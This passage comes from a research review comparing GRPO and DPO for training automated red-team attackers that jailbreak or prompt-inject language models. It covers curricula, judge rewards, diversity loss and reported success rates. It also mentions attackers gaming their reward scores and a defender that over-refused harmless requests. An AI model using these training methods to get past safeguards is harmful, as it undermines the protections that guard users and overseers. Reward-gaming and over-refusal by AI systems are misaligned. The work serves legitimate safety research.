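These figures measure defenders, and a strong defender does not prove that its attacker was strong. When the attacker was fixed instead of trained, the Qwen defender's HarmBench figure rose only from 4.7% to 5.1%, though its WildJailbreak figure nearly doubled, to 16.6%. The attacker trained with DPO was itself capable. Given ten tries per case, it succeeded against the original Qwen model in 55.6% of HarmBench cases, a higher rate than two established search methods achieved but lower than that of a third method. The paper reports no comparable test of the attacker trained with GRPO.

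If the benefit comes from the judge's comparisons, an attacker can be trained on them without DPO. In *Learning to Inject* (2026), a feedback model compares each new attack with the best one so far. The probability that the new attack is better forms part of a numerical reward, so attempts in a group can receive different rewards even when they all fail.

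## Red-team attackers trained on numerical rewards

Most recent attackers learn from numerical rewards, usually with GRPO, rather than from preference pairs. Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues chose GRPO over DPO for RL-Hammer because they considered reliable preference labels for attacks hard to obtain (*RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, 2025). That concern is reasonable when both attacks in a pair fail, but when one succeeds and the other fails, the label comes from the same checker as GRPO's reward. The difference between the two kinds of training therefore matters most when successes are rare.

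### The cold-start problem

Yin and colleagues separate sparse rewards from a complete absence of rewards. They call a group of K attacks informative if it isn't silent. If s(z) is the probability that a single attack succeeds on test case z, the share of informative groups is

Λ = average over z of [1 − (1 − s(z))^K − s(z)^K]

Against a robust target, s(z) is close to zero on nearly every test case, so Λ is too. This leaves the attacker with almost nothing to learn from, which is known as the cold-start problem.

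A better learning rule can help when successful attacks are rare, but it doesn't solve the problem of groups in which every attack fails. Yin and colleagues used PISmith, a variant of GRPO designed for rare successes. It multiplies the advantages of successful attacks by a factor that grows as the average reward falls, and it adds a bonus for unpredictable text. On InjecAgent, a benchmark in which the agent has only two tools, PISmith's attacker succeeded 95% of the time against GPT-5-nano, compared with 11% for plain GRPO. But when every attack in a group fails, every advantage is zero, so the larger factor makes no difference. The bonus still changes the policy, but there is no successful attack to reinforce.

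Their remedy is a curriculum in which the attacker, the training tasks and the algorithm stay the same while the target changes from a weaker model to more robust ones. Before each stage, they freeze the attacker and check whether it ever succeeds against the next target. If it doesn't, they look for an easier target to put in between.

The table shows success rates on AgentDyn, a benchmark of 560 prompt-injection cases. GPT-5.6-Terra is more robust than GPT-5.6-Luna.

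| Targets during training, in order | Tested against | Success in 1 attempt | Success within 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | Luna | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Luna | Luna | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna | Luna | 66.3% | 87.5% |
| Terra | Terra | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5-nano, Terra | Terra | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna, Terra | Terra | 18.3% | 45.0% |

The second and third rows differ only in the first target, so an easy first stage isn't enough. The attacker trained against GPT-4o-mini did well against that model, but it used the kind of attacks that Luna reliably rejected. The comparison between the last two rows is less clean because the longer curriculum also included an extra training stage.

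The check before the Terra stage better explains the difference. On the training tasks, the attacker that had faced only GPT-5-nano failed in all 1,800 attempts against Terra. After a stage against Luna, it succeeded in 1.9% of attempts. Those successes came from 11 of the 180 tasks, so about 94% of groups of ten attempts would still have had no successes to learn from. Training against Terra then raised the share of these tasks solved within ten attempts from 6.1% to 58.3%, and so a stage can evidently begin with very few informative groups.

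Preference pairs that match a success with a failure would not ease the cold-start problem, because each pair also requires a success. Pairs of failures ranked by progress might ease it, but this is an inference. The attackers in TrajRed and ASTPrompter had some successes before training, so neither experiment tested a true cold start.

*Learning to Inject* comes closer, because its judge can rank attacks that all fail. Its attacker reached a 58.0% success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 23.6% for the best handwritten template. Against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection, it reached 21.9%, while the templates failed completely. However, the method trains separately on each test case and can try up to 260 attacks, an advantage that a fixed template lacks. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the judge's feedback.

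### Training against two targets at once

RL-Hammer also uses an easier target, but trains the attacker on it and the robust target at the same time. Wen and colleagues first tried plain GRPO with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the attacker. It reached about 60% success against an undefended copy of the same model but stayed near zero against models with defences. Training on the easy target first and then switching to the robust one didn't help either, because the attacker had become too specialized.

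They therefore tested every attack on both targets and gave it a reward of

- 1 if it worked on both
- α if it worked only on the robust target
- 1 − α if it worked only on the easy target
- 0 if it worked on neither

where α is between 0 and 1. With this reward, the attacker reached 98% against GPT-4o. An attacker trained only on the easy target scored 0% there. An attacker trained with both GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 among its targets reached 72% against GPT-5.

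The reward acts as a progress score, because it can rank two attacks that both fail against the robust target. But when every attack in a group fails against that target, GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the 1 − α weight on the easy one. Suppose three of eight such attacks work on the easy target. The three earn 1 − α and the other five earn zero, so their advantages are +1.29 and −0.77, whatever the value of α. Until an attack works on the robust target, the attacker therefore trains as strongly on the easy target as if it were the only one, and progress on the robust target depends on whether some of those attacks transfer. They did transfer to GPT-4o, but when Yin and colleagues ran RL-Hammer against the two GPT-5.6 models, its success rate ended at 0% on both.

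The same arithmetic may explain why a separate bonus for correct formatting failed. Wen and colleagues required attacks to follow a fixed format, which prevented extremely long outputs. When they added a bonus for following it, even a small one, the attacker learned the format but not how to succeed. If no attack in a group succeeds, the bonus can be the only difference between attempts, and dividing by the standard deviation enlarges it to the size of any other reward. Wen and colleagues avoided the problem by rewarding only attacks that both succeeded and had the right format.

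Ordinary preference pairs would probably have the same fault, because each pair gets full weight no matter how small the difference in scores behind its label. Weighting each pair by that difference, as TrajRed does, should keep the effect of a small bonus small. Nobody has compared the two methods on this point.

Wen and colleagues also removed the penalty for moving away from the reference policy, because even a weak penalty lowered the attacker's final reward. This could be a disadvantage for DPO, whose loss measures every change from a reference policy. The effect may be slight in practice, since noise-free labels let DPO move the policy arbitrarily far.

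### Dense scores from a judge

An earlier attempt to train an attacker and a defender together, in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, had found GRPO unstable and preferred DPO. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, returned to GRPO with denser rewards. In their method, AdvGRPO, GPT-4.1 rates the target's reply from 0 to 10 for relevance to the attacker's goal (a), harmfulness (c) and detail (d). The main reward is

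a × (c + d) / 200

A second score rates the attacker's own text, for example on whether it still pursues the assigned goal. This score can differ between attacks even when all of them fail. The method normalizes each score separately within the group before adding them, so that a score with a wide spread doesn't dominate the sum.

Training raised a 14-billion-parameter attacker's success rate against GPT-4.1 from 23.3% to 79.1% on held-out requests from AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. A smaller reasoning model, Qwen3.5-9B, went from 0.0% to 79.1%. Its main obstacle was probably its own refusal to write attacks rather than a cold start, since the untrained 14-billion-parameter model already had some success against the same target. Bullwinkel and colleagues added a score for the attacker's reasoning that penalized these refusals. But removing a model's refusals isn't enough to make it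 a good attacker. A version of the 14-billion-parameter model without them succeeded only 22.5% of the time, about the same as the original.

Bullwinkel and colleagues removed three parts of their method one at a time: the separate normalization, the ten-step turns between attacker and defender, and the attacker's training before the defender joined. They ran each version three times, and all of them trained stably. But no version removed the denser rewards, so we can't tell from this experiment whether those rewards made GRPO stable.

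The attacker's early training seemed to make the defender safer. Without it, WildJailbreak attacks on the finished defender succeeded 32.1% of the time rather than 21.8%, although the results varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of 16.9 points) that this difference could be chance. Bullwinkel and colleagues explain that a defender facing an untrained attacker wins nearly every time, so its rewards barely vary. An untrained attacker can therefore leave the defender without a learning signal too.

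The table compares defenders trained from Qwen2.5-7B against attackers of the same size. The last two rows come from the earlier game. Lower figures are better.

| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGRPO | 8.1 | 31.7 | 25.7 |
| Earlier game with GRPO | 14.9 | 22.3 | 31.7 |
| Earlier game with DPO and comparisons | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |

AdvGRPO beat the earlier GRPO version on two tests and lost on the third. The defender trained on pairs was the safest on all three, but it complied with only 81.2% of harmless requests in a test of excessive refusals, compared with 95.6% for AdvGRPO. The studies used different judges and training procedures, so the comparison provides little evidence about pairs themselves. It does suggest that GRPO can work in this setting but does not yet match DPO's safety.

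### Scores that reward the wrong thing

Every extra score gives the attacker another way to earn reward without finding a weakness. AdvGRPO's main formula, for example, gives half the maximum reward to a reply rated 10 for relevance, 10 for detail and 0 for harm. In multi-turn conversations, attackers often began answering the harmful request themselves instead of trying to make the target answer it. Bullwinkel and colleagues added a rule that set the score for the attacker's text to zero when its layout suggested that the attacker was answering the request.

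How a win is defined can create similar problems. In the earlier game, reversing the defender's preferences would have let the attacker win by making the defender produce gibberish. The researchers instead rewarded the attacker when the defender complied with harmful requests or deflected harmless ones.

Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B as an attacker on many goals described in plain language. The reward was −0.2 for a badly formatted output, 0 for a failed attack and 1 for a successful one. A language model judged whether attacks succeeded. They then tested the attacker with different scorers from the one used in training. On goals from training, scored by a larger judge model, the success rate rose from 33.9% to 85%. On new goals, scored by programmed detectors, it rose only from 20.9%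 to 29.4%. The smaller gain could come from the unfamiliar goals, the change of scorer or both.

The detectors also missed harmful code in programming languages for which they had no patterns, so they counted successful attacks as failures. In earlier experiments with a single detector as the reward, the attacker produced simpler attacks and exploited the detector more often. Padmakumar and colleagues found no significant exploitation after they switched to many goals and a judge with a written rubric for each goal.

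Even a perfectly accurate check of the target's actions can't show whether an attack failed because the target resisted it or because the target was unable to carry it out. This probably explains the result for TrajRed's smallest target. Larger targets have the same problem to a lesser degree. When Wen and colleagues gave GPT-4o harmful goals from AgentDojo as if they were the user's own request, it completed only 63% of them.

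Preference pairs can reduce one kind of judge error, inconsistent scoring. The earlier game tested this for defenders, but it remains an inference for attackers. But a judge that wrongly favours a feature such as length will still favour it when comparing two outputs. DPO could make such errors worse because it gives the most weight to pairs where the policy's ranking disagrees with the label, and some of those labels will be wrong.

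Comparing two failed attacks is riskier if the judge doesn't see the target's response. The feedback model in *Learning to Inject* predicts which attack is more likely to work from only the attacks, the goal and the user's task. Before the first success, it also strongly influences which attack becomes the reference for later comparisons, so one mistaken preference could affect many of them.

### When the target changes

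An attack may stop working once developers retrain the target. GRPO mostly avoids this problem because it tests new attacks on the current target in each round of training and then discards them. This requires many queries, which Wen and colleagues name as a main limitation of their method.

Stored preference pairs can go out of date in two ways. The attacker may have changed since it generated them, but DPO still works fairly well in that case. The target may also have changed, so that the labels record how the old target behaved, and DPO has no way to correct for that. If the chosen attack no longer works, the pair still trains the attacker to prefer it.

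The evidence on how quickly labels go out of date is mixed. Yin and colleagues trained an attacker against Meta's Muse-Spark-1.2, where it succeeded within ten attempts on 82.3% of cases. Without further training, it succeeded on 73.9% against Muse-Spark-1.3, a newer version that Meta had reported to be more resistant, so labels from the old version would probably have stayed useful. But most of AdvAgent's successful attacks failed against an agent running another company's model. Labels may go out of date fastest when the defender is trained on the attacker's own successes, because each repair is aimed at exactly those attacks.

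Offline pairs therefore make a changing target harder to deal with, while freshly collected pairs, as in the earlier game, should leave the problem about as hard as it is under GRPO. A developer could also retest stored attacks on the new target to get current labels, which would avoid writing new attacks but still require running the target. These conclusions follow from how the methods work, and none of the attacker studies tested them directly.

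### Attacks that become alike

Beutel and colleagues described the loss of variety in 2024. Reinforcement learning tended to repeat nearly the same successful attack, while prompting a model without training it gave varied attacks that seldom worked. They first had a language model generate many different goals, each with its own test for success. They then trained an attacker that made several attempts in a row, could see its earlier ones, and earned reward for succeeding in a new way. They measured novelty by the style of an attack, so that a change of topic alone would not count. Their attacks were considerably more varied than those of earlier general methods and still effective.

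Attackers trained only on success continue to lose diversity. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) used GRPO to train a 14-billion-parameter attacker against a smaller defender, training the defender after every two attacker updates. For each harmful request, Tava measured the average distance between numerical representations of eight attacks and divided it by the same measure for the untrained attacker. After 24 updates, this ratio was 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 in three runs, so the attacker lost more than a third of its original diversity in each run.

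During training, first-attempt success rose from 4% or less to between 58% and 85%, and the share of groups with a learning signal rose from 39% to 89%. A developer who tracked only these two measures would have missed the narrowing.

The size of the loss is less certain. Attacks grew longer during training, and longer attacks tend to lie closer together on this measure. Comparing attacks of similar length gave retention of 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72. Tava also decided when to stop after seeing that variety had fallen, which could exaggerate the loss. No run used a fixed defender or a different reward, so the study can't show what caused the loss.

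Bullwinkel and colleagues saw the same narrowing and tried two methods that keep the choice of words more random. One raised the average distance between attacks from 0.30 to 0.34 but cut the success rate from 83.9% to 73.4%. The other changed neither figure much. They conclude that the narrowing occurs in the choice of strategy, because GRPO reinforces whatever works reliably and does not reward the attacker for trying alternatives.

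Rewarding variety directly has had mixed results. Wen and colleagues tried four measures of variety. Each one improved when they added it to the reward, and success stayed at 98% or higher, but the attacks often used the same strategy with superficial changes or irrelevant additions. Different random starting points did lead to different strategies, so training several attackers may produce variety better than rewarding a single attacker for it.

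Padmakumar and colleagues rewarded attacks for differing from a fixed set written by the untrained model. Variety and success on new goals both improved with one group of settings, but training collapsed with another. Each result comes from a single run, and they tested only an equal weighting of the two rewards. The design also lets an attacker earn the variety reward by repeating a single attack that differs from everything in the fixed set.

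Training attackers on pairs of successful and failed attacks would probably reduce variety as much as training on numerical rewards does, because both reinforce whatever wins. In the mathematics experiments of Lanchantin and colleagues, online DPO and GRPO both made the model's output more predictable, but none of these attacker studies compares the two approaches' effects on variety. Pairs could help if their labels reflected novelty. Two successful attacks earn the same pass/fail reward, but a judge could prefer the one that exposes a new weakness. Judges may find that comparison easier than scoring each attack's novelty, though superficial changes could fool them either way.
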